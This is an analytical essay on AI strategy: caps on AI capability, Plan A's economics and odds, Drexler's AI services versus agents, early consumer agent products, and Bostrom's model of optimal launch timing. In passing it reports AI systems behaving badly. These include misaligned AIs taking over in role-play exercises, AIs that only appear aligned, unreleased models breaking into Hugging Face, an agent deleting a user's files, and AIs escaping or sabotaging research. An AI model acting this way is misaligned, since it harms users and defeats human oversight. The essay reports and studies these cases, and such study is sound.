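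In the scenario, this growth worries governments, so they limit it to about one doubling a year. One reason Alexander gives is that if the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and the United States could easily crush its rival. To limit growth, governments cap the number of chips and robots and make companies buy tradable permits for them. Permit revenue funds a citizens' dividend, a regular income for people whether or not they work.

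By 2032 or 2033 the economy is growing by about 85% a year. The dividend starts in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Robots have built enough new apartment buildings for anyone who wants a good home, and most goods are very cheap. Alexander also expects AI to cure various diseases, and gives cancer by 2035 as an example. According to a footnote that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the world economy grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year, and real wealth per person rises about as much.

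The dividend figures are a poor guide to what a household could buy. They rise 64-fold in two years, but an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in that time. Alexander links the dividend to the supply of compute and adjusts the dollar amounts for an extreme fall in prices. Much of the increase must come from those choices or from paying out a larger share of the economy, rather than from growth in output.

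How much of this reaches poor countries depends on American generosity. In the scenario, the American government pays the dividend to everyone in the world, but foreigners get less than citizens. Kokotajlo says this is what would probably happen. The authors would prefer more for foreigners, and equal payments in the long run.

Many economists would find even the lower growth figures hard to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain even double-digit growth, which has no historical precedent. Some also expected energy shortages, chip shortages and slow data center construction to hold growth back. The commentator James Pethokoukis, in *Superintelligence soon* (2026), finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one.

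The lack of a precedent is weaker evidence than it seems, because no economy has ever had workers that factories could produce. Physical shortages are a better objection, since the artificial workforce can grow only as fast as people and machines can build power plants and chip factories. Mowshowitz thinks the projections are too optimistic but not crazy, and that the plan would still work if growth were much slower. The plan could probably still prevent catastrophe in that case, but it would be less effective at raising living standards, because if AI still took most jobs, the dividend would have to support nearly everyone from a much smaller economy.

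Kokotajlo expects that with full growth, people will like the wealth but find the social changes "bewildering and scary". Existing political factions would probably fall apart, and AIs would come up with many of the ideas that replaced today's ideologies.

### Why the authors would not stop earlier

The authors agree that a halt at today's level would also make people better off. Kokotajlo guesses that present models alone would change the world over the next twenty years about as much as the internet did, because people have hardly begun to find uses for them. His main reason for going further is that he expects any shutdown agreement to collapse, perhaps when a new president takes office. If researchers make faster progress under the agreement, it doesn't have to last as long.

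Expert-level AI is supposed to provide that progress. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers to solve alignment alone. But with a billion honest AIs of their own ability, each thinking a hundred times faster, he thinks they could plausibly finish in a few years. Setting the limit this high also helps the legal projects stay ahead of any covert project.

The level of the best human experts is meant to be the highest that governments can safely allow. AI at this level is close enough to present systems that today's alignment methods might mostly work, and a human expert can still judge whether it has done a task properly. Safety would also depend partly on containing and monitoring the AIs. None of this would be enough for a superintelligence, whose work people might not understand.

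The plan's weak point is that the AIs have to be honest before anyone can rely on their research. Scher and colleagues call it a gamble to depend on AI for alignment research. Kokotajlo says people he has talked to at their institute expect the plan to fail early, when officials approve an AI that only seems to be aligned. He expects researchers to produce expert-level AIs that are honest in tested situations, then use those AIs to look for something more reliable. He does not claim that researchers could prove the expert-level AIs safe in every situation. Whether this works depends on how differently the AIs behave in untested situations, which is hard to find out by testing.

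The group has some evidence from about 100 role-playing exercises in which participants act as governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the United States and China had already decided to attempt something like Plan A, and those exercises went much better on average. In roughly two of those ten, though, the players only restricted compute for AI development, without the transparency that Plan A requires. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress in several years. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

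The authors expect this kind of failure from a plain halt, but ten games can't show how likely it is. The organizers designed the games, and the players could only guess what a real government would do. The games are more useful for finding ways a plan might fail than for choosing between plans.

The authors also don't claim to know exactly where the pause should come or how long it should last. Kokotajlo says people will have to decide both at the time, with better information. If he became convinced that an agreement could last for decades, he would probably favor something much more like Plan S.

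### The authors' odds

The six authors give a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he says his co-authors' figures differ. He compares the plan to Russian roulette with everyone in the world, and recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Combining the two estimates gives about a 4% to 17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe.

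He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. This could happen at any time but is most likely in the early years, when regulators have little experience. The second most likely failure is that the agreement breaks down, perhaps because of something unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan.

A 15% risk is attractive only to someone who expects a higher risk without the plan. Kokotajlo does, because he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Davidson points out that the comparison changes for someone less pessimistic. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster hardly matters. But if the risk of extinction was only 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, the plan's buildup of chips could make an explosion possible and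 greatly increase the danger.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, does not know which of these worlds he lives in. He suggests that supporters and critics agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an unusually severe pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Each side could accept this because it expects events to prove it right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since people have already ignored many warning signs that once seemed obvious. Plan A faces a further difficulty because, if Kokotajlo is right about 2028, AI companies might automate their research before unemployment came close to 25%.

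### Whether this is still limited AI

The AI in Plan A is limited in that developers could build something stronger, but it lacks most of the limits that made Dai's version look easy. Dai rated his systems' autonomy as low because people stay involved in their decisions. Under Plan A, when only 8% of Americans work, AIs must be making most of the ordinary decisions in the economy, and people can't review the choices of a workforce that outnumbers them and thinks a hundred times faster. Dai also rated the safety work as easy, which doesn't fit a plan with a 15% chance of catastrophe.

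Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Plan A, complained that it was just another proposal to pause and work out what to do. According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replied that Plan A recommends "scaling quickly" to the level of top human experts and pausing only then. This answers Tabarrok, but it also confirms that Plan A partly follows another story on Dai's list, the Research Assistant, in which people use AI helpers on the way to something more powerful. Plan A keeps the international agreement from the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver.

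One possible reply is that a lower ceiling is safer in any one year but has to hold for many more years. This defense is reasonable, but it means giving up the idea that the interim period would be fairly safe. People who want cures and higher incomes at low risk would need a lower ceiling and would have to accept slower growth.

### Whether people would still hold the choice

The plan assumes that after years of living among expert-level AIs, people would still decide whether to build superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks they would never get to make that decision. He argues that with millions of AIs as able as top human experts, superintelligence would arrive within a few years rather than in 2040.

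Kokotajlo answers that governments would decide which experiments the AIs could run and how much compute they could use, and could keep extending the pause. Superintelligence would not be hard to build at that point, so only government enforcement would prevent it. The commenter is probably right about what would happen if that enforcement stopped. A ceiling at this level requires much stricter enforcement than one at today's level, because anyone who wanted to break it could have millions of expert AI researchers to help.

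Governments might also lose interest in what their citizens want. Kokotajlo lists mass unemployment among the five main dangers of superintelligence partly because he thinks rulers have less reason to care about people who contribute little to the economy or the army. Plan A creates much the same situation in the mid-2030s, before superintelligence exists. Kokotajlo relies on the dividend to preserve people's economic power, and on transparency and honest AI advisers to help them notice and resist any attempt to take away their political power. He admits these measures may not be enough. The dividend in particular is a weak protection, because a government that gets its revenue from chip and robot permits doesn't need its citizens to work and could stop paying them.

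People might also keep the power to decide but decide badly. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that inspections can produce evidence of a problem, but can't force a regulator to report it or a president to act on it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people and AIs working on alignment together to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. Even so, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

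One of the group's exercises went much as Soares fears, although its players were racing rather than following Plan A. AIs at several companies warned that they could not safely align the next generation and recommended a pause. The people playing the chief executives told them to go faster, because otherwise a competitor would win. Executives would have less reason to say this under Plan A, since their competitors would face the same ceiling. But governments would still have reason to hurry if they thought the agreement was about to fail, and Kokotajlo himself says a complete pause might then be worse than moving faster.

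### What people would owe the AIs

Kokotajlo describes expert-level AIs as an artificial population and superintelligence as a new kind of mind. If such AIs can suffer or have other interests, the plan needs to explain how people may treat them during the years when governments hold them at a fixed level. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* notes that one of the scenario's appendices covers AI welfare as part of the larger system for controlling the AIs.

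A control plan is an odd place to discuss how AIs should be treated, because its designers want to know what treatment will make AIs cooperate. A moral account would also have to cover AIs that pose no danger and could be mistreated without harming anyone else. Alexander, for example, says that if AIs escaped or came close to escaping, people should be prepared to trade with them instead of treating them purely as enemies. This gives people a reason to deal fairly with AIs that have some bargaining power, but it leaves open what people owe to obedient ones.

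Holding an AI at a fixed level of ability is not obviously wrong in itself, since nobody wrongs a person by declining to make them more intelligent. Putting AIs to work and experimenting on them raise harder questions. Under the plan, researchers would repeatedly retrain AIs to change their values and deliberately create some misaligned ones to study. An artificial workforce that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in five years, so even a small wrong to each AI would soon add up. Halting at today's level would leave fewer and less capable AIs to worry about, but it would not avoid the issue, because existing models would keep running.

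The authors could answer that nobody yet knows whether AIs have interests, and that a long pause would give researchers time to find out. But by then most people would be living on the proceeds of the AIs' work and have a strong motive to conclude that the AIs have no interests.

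## Third position: limited AI that competes without a global agreement

Shah thought safe AI might be as useful as any other kind. If so, developers would have no reason to abandon it, and people could benefit from it for years without a treaty. This position limits what AI does on its own, but not how capable it becomes. People would delay handing control to an AI with long-term goals because they would gain little by doing it early.

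### Learning what not to do

Shah set out the idea in a 2019 essay on following human norms. He divided the problem of giving AI the right aims into learning what to do and learning what not to do. Ordinary AI research already makes progress on the first. Catastrophe happens when a capable system hasn't learned what not to do, so Shah thought safety researchers needed to make progress on the second. The AI would only have to avoid mistakes so bad that people couldn't go on to build a better one.

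Norms are a group's shared, mostly unwritten rules, such as not taking other people's things. Somebody who hires a cleaner doesn't put "don't smash the vases" in the contract. An AI might infer such rules from what it sees. An unbroken vase in a busy house suggests that people avoid knocking it over, and a clean carpet suggests that they take off muddy shoes. Researchers could also train an AI to join teams it has never practiced with, so that it would have to work out each team's customs.

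Shah expected norms to be easier to learn than a full account of human values. People find their values hard to define and may not fully know them, but they learn their society's norms fairly well. Researchers can already check whether a system follows a familiar norm. Societies also already use norms to manage people, with rules and punishments that work even on those with selfish aims. Shah did not claim that norm-following is easier than other approaches to safety.

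In his success story, AI speeds up progress while people decide the overall direction. They might eventually want an AI that acts on their values without supervision, for example to settle other planets. They could then take time to work out what those values are, solve alignment for that kind of AI, and build it.

The weak point is that norms have to keep up with changes in the world. One reader worried that a capable AI would find harmful plans that no existing rule forbids. Shah thought this very likely if the norms never changed, but possibly avoidable if they changed as fast as the world did. That condition is hard to meet for a plan to raise living standards, which is supposed to change the world quickly.

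### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* by looking at how companies already develop AI. He thinks people picture advanced AI too much like a person, as one mind that learns, plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals. He expects a large collection of services instead, each of which does a bounded task and stops.

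Drexler's standard example is a translation system, which takes in one text and produces another. Extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology might improve its translations, but a plan to change the world would not. Drexler thinks a large enough collection of services could do anything a general AI could, provided that the services included developing new ones. Development systems would interpret a customer's request, ask questions, propose designs, test them, and monitor the results.

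Drexler applies this to medical research. Safety researchers had warned that an autonomous AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He instead divides the work among separate systems that design experiments, analyze data or criticize proposals, while people decide which projects to fund and which treatments to try on patients. The law already requires much of this oversight, so a less careful competitor couldn't easily avoid it.

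Drexler argues that services would also win customers. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and an autonomous general agent would need the same abilities in one system that is harder to build and test. Separate services can also check one another's work. He accepts that people will let AI make decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defense or financial trading. He thinks they have much less reason to give up strategic decisions, because an AI that could make those decisions well could instead offer people excellent options to choose from.

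If Drexler is right, people could keep control without a treaty, but they might not gain any time. His AI services are limited in scope but not in ability, and he expects them to become superintelligent and to speed up AI research along the way. Alignment researchers could therefore have fewer years to work than under a capability ceiling, though they would have better tools.

People could also use the services to build the autonomous agents that Drexler wants to avoid, and he thinks somebody probably will "unless actively prevented". He hopes that AI security services with far greater resources could contain such agents. That would partly replace a treaty, but only if the defenders were ready before the agents appeared and stayed ahead of them.

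### Why buyers might prefer agents

The main objection, which predates both proposals, is that AI that only advises people will lose to AI that acts. Gwern Branwen argues this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay takes its idea of a tool from Holden Karnofsky, a charity researcher who later worked on AI risk. A tool, such as Google Maps, works out the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent, such as a self-driving car, also carries it out.

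Part of Branwen's argument is economic. If a job takes an hour of AI work and an hour of human review, making the AI ten times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66. Even an infinitely fast AI could only cut it to 60. As AI improves, the human reviewer accounts for a growing share of the delay, and a company gains more by removing the reviewer.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where humans and computers play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, the players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, Branwen writes, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

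Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an AI has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from no to yes. To reach an error rate of ε, it needs roughly 1/ε random examples, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it can choose each one, because each choice can halve the remaining uncertainty. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 examples instead of 1,000. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached a professional level by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

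The learning argument is a weaker case against Drexler than it looks. Many of Branwen's examples are choices a system makes during training or inside a calculation, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing. A translation service could make all of these choices and still only translate. Even AlphaGo could practice by itself and then advise a human player.

A more worrying version comes from *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, so a company can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. If so, even services designed to be bounded might start to behave like agents.

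The economic argument is strong, but more so in some fields than in others. The pressure to remove human review should be greatest in software, trading and personal errands, where the AI's part takes seconds. It should be weaker in medicine, which would provide many of the benefits of an interim period. If a doctor spends two days reviewing the plan for a year-long drug trial, removing the doctor speeds up the work by less than 1%. Branwen grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

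### What people chose in 2025 and 2026

The early market evidence didn't favor agents. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party on a subscriber's computer. The Information reported that the agent missed some of OpenAI's internal goals, including one that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use it. Its use peaked around the launch at four million paying subscribers a week, which was about 11% of those who paid but a very small share of all ChatGPT users.

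The next products did better. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the app. At first, personal users needed a plan starting at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that Dots used a lot of computing power and that the company wanted to learn how people would use them. On December 2, after making Dots more efficient, OpenAI added them to its $20 plan at no extra cost. They are also on by default for enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

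Meta's rival agent, Muse, also launched in September. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it daily, as Dmytro Syzov reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026). This is a fast start, but it's too early to know how many people will keep using it.

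AI companies also want agents for commercial reasons. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to make Codex, its programming product, an "automated teammate" for software developers, and that it needed much better agents to justify higher prices. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps. These are sellers' hopes for their own products, but they help explain why large companies are moving away from AI that only answers questions.

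However, customers have not asked for unlimited agents. Dots can find a lower price for a television and prepare a refund request, but they wait for the user's approval before starting the refund. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that each person decides how much access the agent gets. Meta runs each user's agent on a separate virtual computer, and another system checks whether the agent is only reading information online or trying to change something. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* judges this security design to be the most persuasive part of Meta's case for Muse.

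Users have reason to care about limits on AI agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave a different agent access to her email and the agent deleted files from her computer. Other businesses also limit agents. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use them.

So there is a market for agents with restrictions, which partly supports Shah and Drexler. But there is little sign that people will pay extra for an AI that does less. Most people will use Muse for free, and Dots came with a subscription that people already had. Neither launch shows what customers would choose if an equally good agent with fewer restrictions cost the same. Hospitals and banks might pay more for close human control because the law holds them responsible for mistakes. That demand would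 come from regulation, though it would not need a global agreement.

### Low autonomy and supervised agents

Market evidence suggests that the low autonomy in Dai's story would not last without the agreement. Agents already watch their owners' bills, look for apartments and rearrange schedules, and the owners step in mainly to approve certain actions. This arrangement is closer to Dai's Corrigible Contender, which he expected to be much harder to make safe.

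Drexler could answer that many of these products are still services. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes "agentic" systems as a way of organizing bounded tasks. AIs propose competing plans, people choose among them, and other AIs carry out parts of the chosen plan with a fixed budget and limited authority. A Dot that requests a refund fits this description. But OpenAI also suggests letting a Dot keep looking for customers as a business grows, and that task has no natural end. Drexler warned in his 2019 report that AI with open-ended goals, such as making money, would present particularly difficult problems.

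Supervised agents might still be safe enough for an interim period. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects most strongly to systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. An agent that stays within such limits and asks before taking serious steps is much less worrying. But supervision works only if the agent asks, and OpenAI's agents didn't ask before they broke into Hugging Face. It also depends on people reading what they approve, and Branwen expects them to lose the ability to check an AI's work as they come to rely on it.

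Companies may have little reason to slow their customers down. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so Meta would miss out on the fee whenever a user hesitates and gives up. In his interview with AI Impacts, Shah himself described a future in which people gradually hand power to AIs that do things better, until the AIs run the whole economy and people have little say. This could happen without anyone being deceived or any single approval being a mistake.

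The consumer evidence doesn't test Drexler's claim about strategic decisions. A person who lets an agent haggle over an internet bill may still want to decide where to live, and a government that automates its paperwork may still insist on deciding whether to go to war. Data on how many users keep the approval step once companies let them turn it off would be more informative.

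## Fourth position: delay costs lives, so any pause should be short

About 170,000 people die every day. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, anyone who proposes delaying it has to take into account the people who would die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a delay is justified despite those deaths. Under many of the assumptions he tests, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

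This is an unusual argument for him to make. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays to technology could in theory be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely, because so many people might live in the future. In the new paper he counts only people alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He also sets aside questions most educated people would find outlandish, such as whether digital minds have moral status. He doesn't claim this is the right way to judge AI policy overall.

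Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and Kokotajlo applies the comparison even to his own plan. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky heart surgery. A healthy person who plays Russian roulette risks a long life for nothing, but a patient with severe heart disease will die soon without the operation. The patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die first.

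### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would be as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People of that age have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, so someone whose risk never rose would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

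(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Someone who cared only about expected years of life would therefore accept a 97% chance of immediate death.

Bostrom told a critic that the model does not show such a risk to be acceptable. He has also called the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%. People also don't value every year equally. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

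### Waiting for a safer launch

The choice becomes more realistic if safety research gradually lowers the risk. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. These are some of Bostrom's results for the best wait, when people value all future years equally:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
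| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45% in the first year. The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31. A reader found the error by reproducing the calculation, and the corrected figure matches Bostrom's formula.

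The best pause is short if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon finished, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. So if researchers could learn little about superintelligence from present models, many lives would be lost for little gain during a long halt at today's level of AI.

Even the best wait leaves a high risk. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the launch still has about a 19% chance of killing everyone. Waiting another year would lower that chance by about two percentage points, but in the model 2.5% of people would die during that year.

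Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which makes short waits look more deadly than they are. In a population of about eight billion, this rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. At a constant death rate of 1%, the best wait in the same example would be about 17 years instead of nine. The best wait is probably between the two, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

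### Why the pause should come late

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterward they can test the actual system and use it to help with the research. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first four months or so, then at 25% for a year, then at 5% or 10% for five years, and finally at 2%. He chose these numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from past research.

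Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and that risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, ending when the fast progress ends. At Bostrom's rates, about a 20% risk would remain. If developers could also choose when AGI arrived, the best plan would be to build it at once and still pause for 1.3 years. The remaining risk would rise to about 26% because researchers would have five fewer years to work before AGI arrived, but people would get the benefits five years sooner.

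Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Scher and colleagues recommend stopping early, which is nearly the opposite. Plan A, like Bostrom, puts its main pause late, but only after several years of deliberately slow development that his model would often shorten.

A late pause depends on AGI being safe to keep in a laboratory while people study it. The Hugging Face break-in, which unreleased models carried out, is evidence against relying on this. In Bostrom's model, the risk comes only at launch, but if an undeployed system can escape or sabotage the research, some of the danger comes earlier, and hurrying to build the system brings that danger forward.

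He also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The starting risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a test each time their work has lowered it by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. Developers launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. These gains require decision-makers to act on bad results.

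Bostrom also warns that the pause that is best in theory may not be achievable. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to support another. A national security exemption could move AI work into the military. Like Davidson, he worries that chips built up during a pause could make progress explosive once it ended. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause for safety work, because that pause would end when a rival caught up. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban, which Dai's story requires, is more likely to become permanent. Whether rivals would comply with any of these pauses is a separate problem.

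### What a better life during the wait would change

Limited AI could weaken the case for hurrying by improving medicine, so that fewer people die before the launch, and by raising living standards, so that the years of waiting are better. Bostrom's model can show how much each matters.

Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let r be the discount rate, or how much less people value a benefit for each year of delay. Let q be the quality of life before the launch divided by the quality afterward, so q = 0.5 means life now is half as good. Let k be the rate at which safety research lowers the risk.

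The unit of value is a year of life at the quality people would have after success. A successful launch is worth V = 1/(m₁ + r). Without discounting (r = 0), V is 1,400 years. If the current risk of failure is p, launching now is worth (1 − p)V.

Waiting slightly longer has two benefits. People enjoy present life, worth q per year, and the risk falls, which is worth kpV per year. The cost is (m₀ + r)(1 − p)V per year, since some people die before the launch and the rest have to wait longer for its benefits. It is time to launch when the benefits no longer exceed the cost:

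q + kpV = (m₀ + r)(1 − p)V.

Dividing by V and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = [(m₀ + r) − q(m₁ + r)] / (m₀ + r + k).

If the risk is already below this level, the best wait is zero. The formula agrees with the threshold in the appendix of Bostrom's paper, which uses different letters. It also reproduces his tables. With q = 1 and a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, it gives a best wait of 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years at a 3% discount rate. With q = 0.5 and the 3% rate, it gives 6.7 years. A 10% yearly fall corresponds to k ≈ 0.105 because the risk falls continuously.

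The comparison below, which Bostrom did not publish, applies the formula to the same 50% starting risk and 10% yearly fall. It assumes that the improvements arrive at the start of the wait and persist.

| Conditions during the wait | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate 1 in 40, life half as good as after success | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Life 80% as good | 9.3 years | 9.2 years |
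| Death rate halved to 1 in 80 | 15.0 years | 9.5 years |
| Both improvements | 15.2 years | 13.4 years |

Without discounting, a large rise in comfort lengthens the wait by only about a month. A person who expects to live 1,400 years after success has little reason to care whether the few years before it are pleasant. Surviving until the launch matters far more, so halving the death rate lengthens the wait by nearly six years. The effect is about the same with q = 1, where the wait rises from 9.4 to 15.3 years.

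Discounting changes this by making the distant future count for much less. At a 3% rate, 1,400 years of future life are worth only about 33 years of life today, so the quality of the next decade matters. Raising that quality from 50% to 80% then lengthens the wait by 2.5 years, nearly as much as halving the death rate does.

A plan that mainly makes people richer therefore does little to answer Bostrom's argument unless people discount the future. A plan that greatly reduces deaths answers it whether or not they do, and could justify a considerably longer pause. The reduction would have to be large, because without discounting, cutting the death rate by a tenth would lengthen the wait by only about ten months.

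The 1,400-year figure that produced the 97% hardly affects the timing. If people never died after a successful launch, the undiscounted wait with q = 1 would fall only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. The timing depends mostly on how fast people die now and how fast safety research progresses.

### Why Bostrom doubts that medicine would improve in time

Bostrom thinks AI just below the level of AGI probably wouldn't reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Outside medicine, he expects even very useful AI to have little immediate effect on death rates, since most people die of aging and disease. The same systems might also help people make biological weapons, undermine political institutions or raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a major war. If the death rate changes sharply around the arrival of AGI, he thinks it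 is more likely to rise than fall.

He calculates the effect of both. In these results AGI is five years away, the risk falls by 5% a year until then, and the pause begins when AGI becomes available. The discount rate is 3% except in the last row.

| Death rate during the pause | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 1 in 20 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
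| Stays at 1 in 40 | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| Falls to 1 in 1,400 | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years | 13.6 years |
| Falls to 1 in 1,400, discount rate 1.5% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 22.2 years | 29.4 years |

Several entries are exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years because safety progress slows sharply at those points in Bostrom's scenarios. He says the pauses at the 3% rate are not dramatically longer. That is fair for low starting risks, but at a starting risk of 50% the pause is almost five times as long. However, a death rate of 1 in 1,400 is what he assumes superintelligence itself would achieve, so limited AI would have to do nearly all of superintelligence's medical work to reach it.

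Bostrom's doubts apply much more strongly to a short pause than to a long one. A pause of a year or two would end before most new drugs had finished their trials, but 20 or 30 years would leave time to test them and distribute them widely. He accepts that major medical advances are more plausible if AGI is decades away. He also points out that people could reasonably choose to wait longer once they saw such an advance coming. If they were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years with less risk of dying than they now face in ten.

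This means the best wait can jump instead of growing gradually. In the example with a 50% starting risk, a 10% yearly fall and no discounting, if the overall death rate drops by 90% after ten years, the formula gives two candidate waits before launch, about nine years and about 32. The longer wait is better, with roughly 1,040 expected years of life against 910. Bostrom's framework can therefore support an interim period of several decades if people have good reason to expect a medical breakthrough of that size.

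One reader on the forum LessWrong complained that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never estimates how likely a breakthrough in life extension is without superintelligence. Bostrom tests many rates of safety progress but treats this possibility mainly as a variation on the results. The complaint is justified, since the probability of such a breakthrough could matter more than many of the refinements he includes. In the same discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favor a slower timeline. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, and he took this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

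### People with less time left

The best launch date differs greatly from person to person. With the same 50% risk, falling by 10% a year, the formula without discounting gives an immediate launch for someone with eight years left to live and a wait of about 13 years for someone with 60 years left. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

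Many ethical theories give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this would usually favor an earlier launch, because the sick, the old and the poor have the strongest reasons to hurry. An interim plan could therefore reduce the conflict by helping those people first. Treating diseases that kill within a few years would do more to make waiting acceptable than raising everyone's income equally.

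If living far beyond 70 added little to a person's life, the best wait would be much longer. Old people would gain less from superintelligence, and young people would risk losing the normal lifespan they could otherwise expect. Bostrom thinks people who believe those extra years add little are confusing old age with poor health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

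### People who do not exist yet

The most important objection to Bostrom's argument is that it leaves out future generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the approach to working out what someone should do if they wanted to stay alive and did not care who they killed. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's future for a tiny chance of immortality.

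Habryka's historical example is weaker than it seems, because the simple model doesn't justify any gamble with less than about a 3% chance of success. But it would justify one with a 10% chance, and most people would probably be horrified if their ancestors had taken that gamble.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his overall position but could be one part of a more complex ethical view, and he thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. The distinction seems right, and it is enough to change the results.

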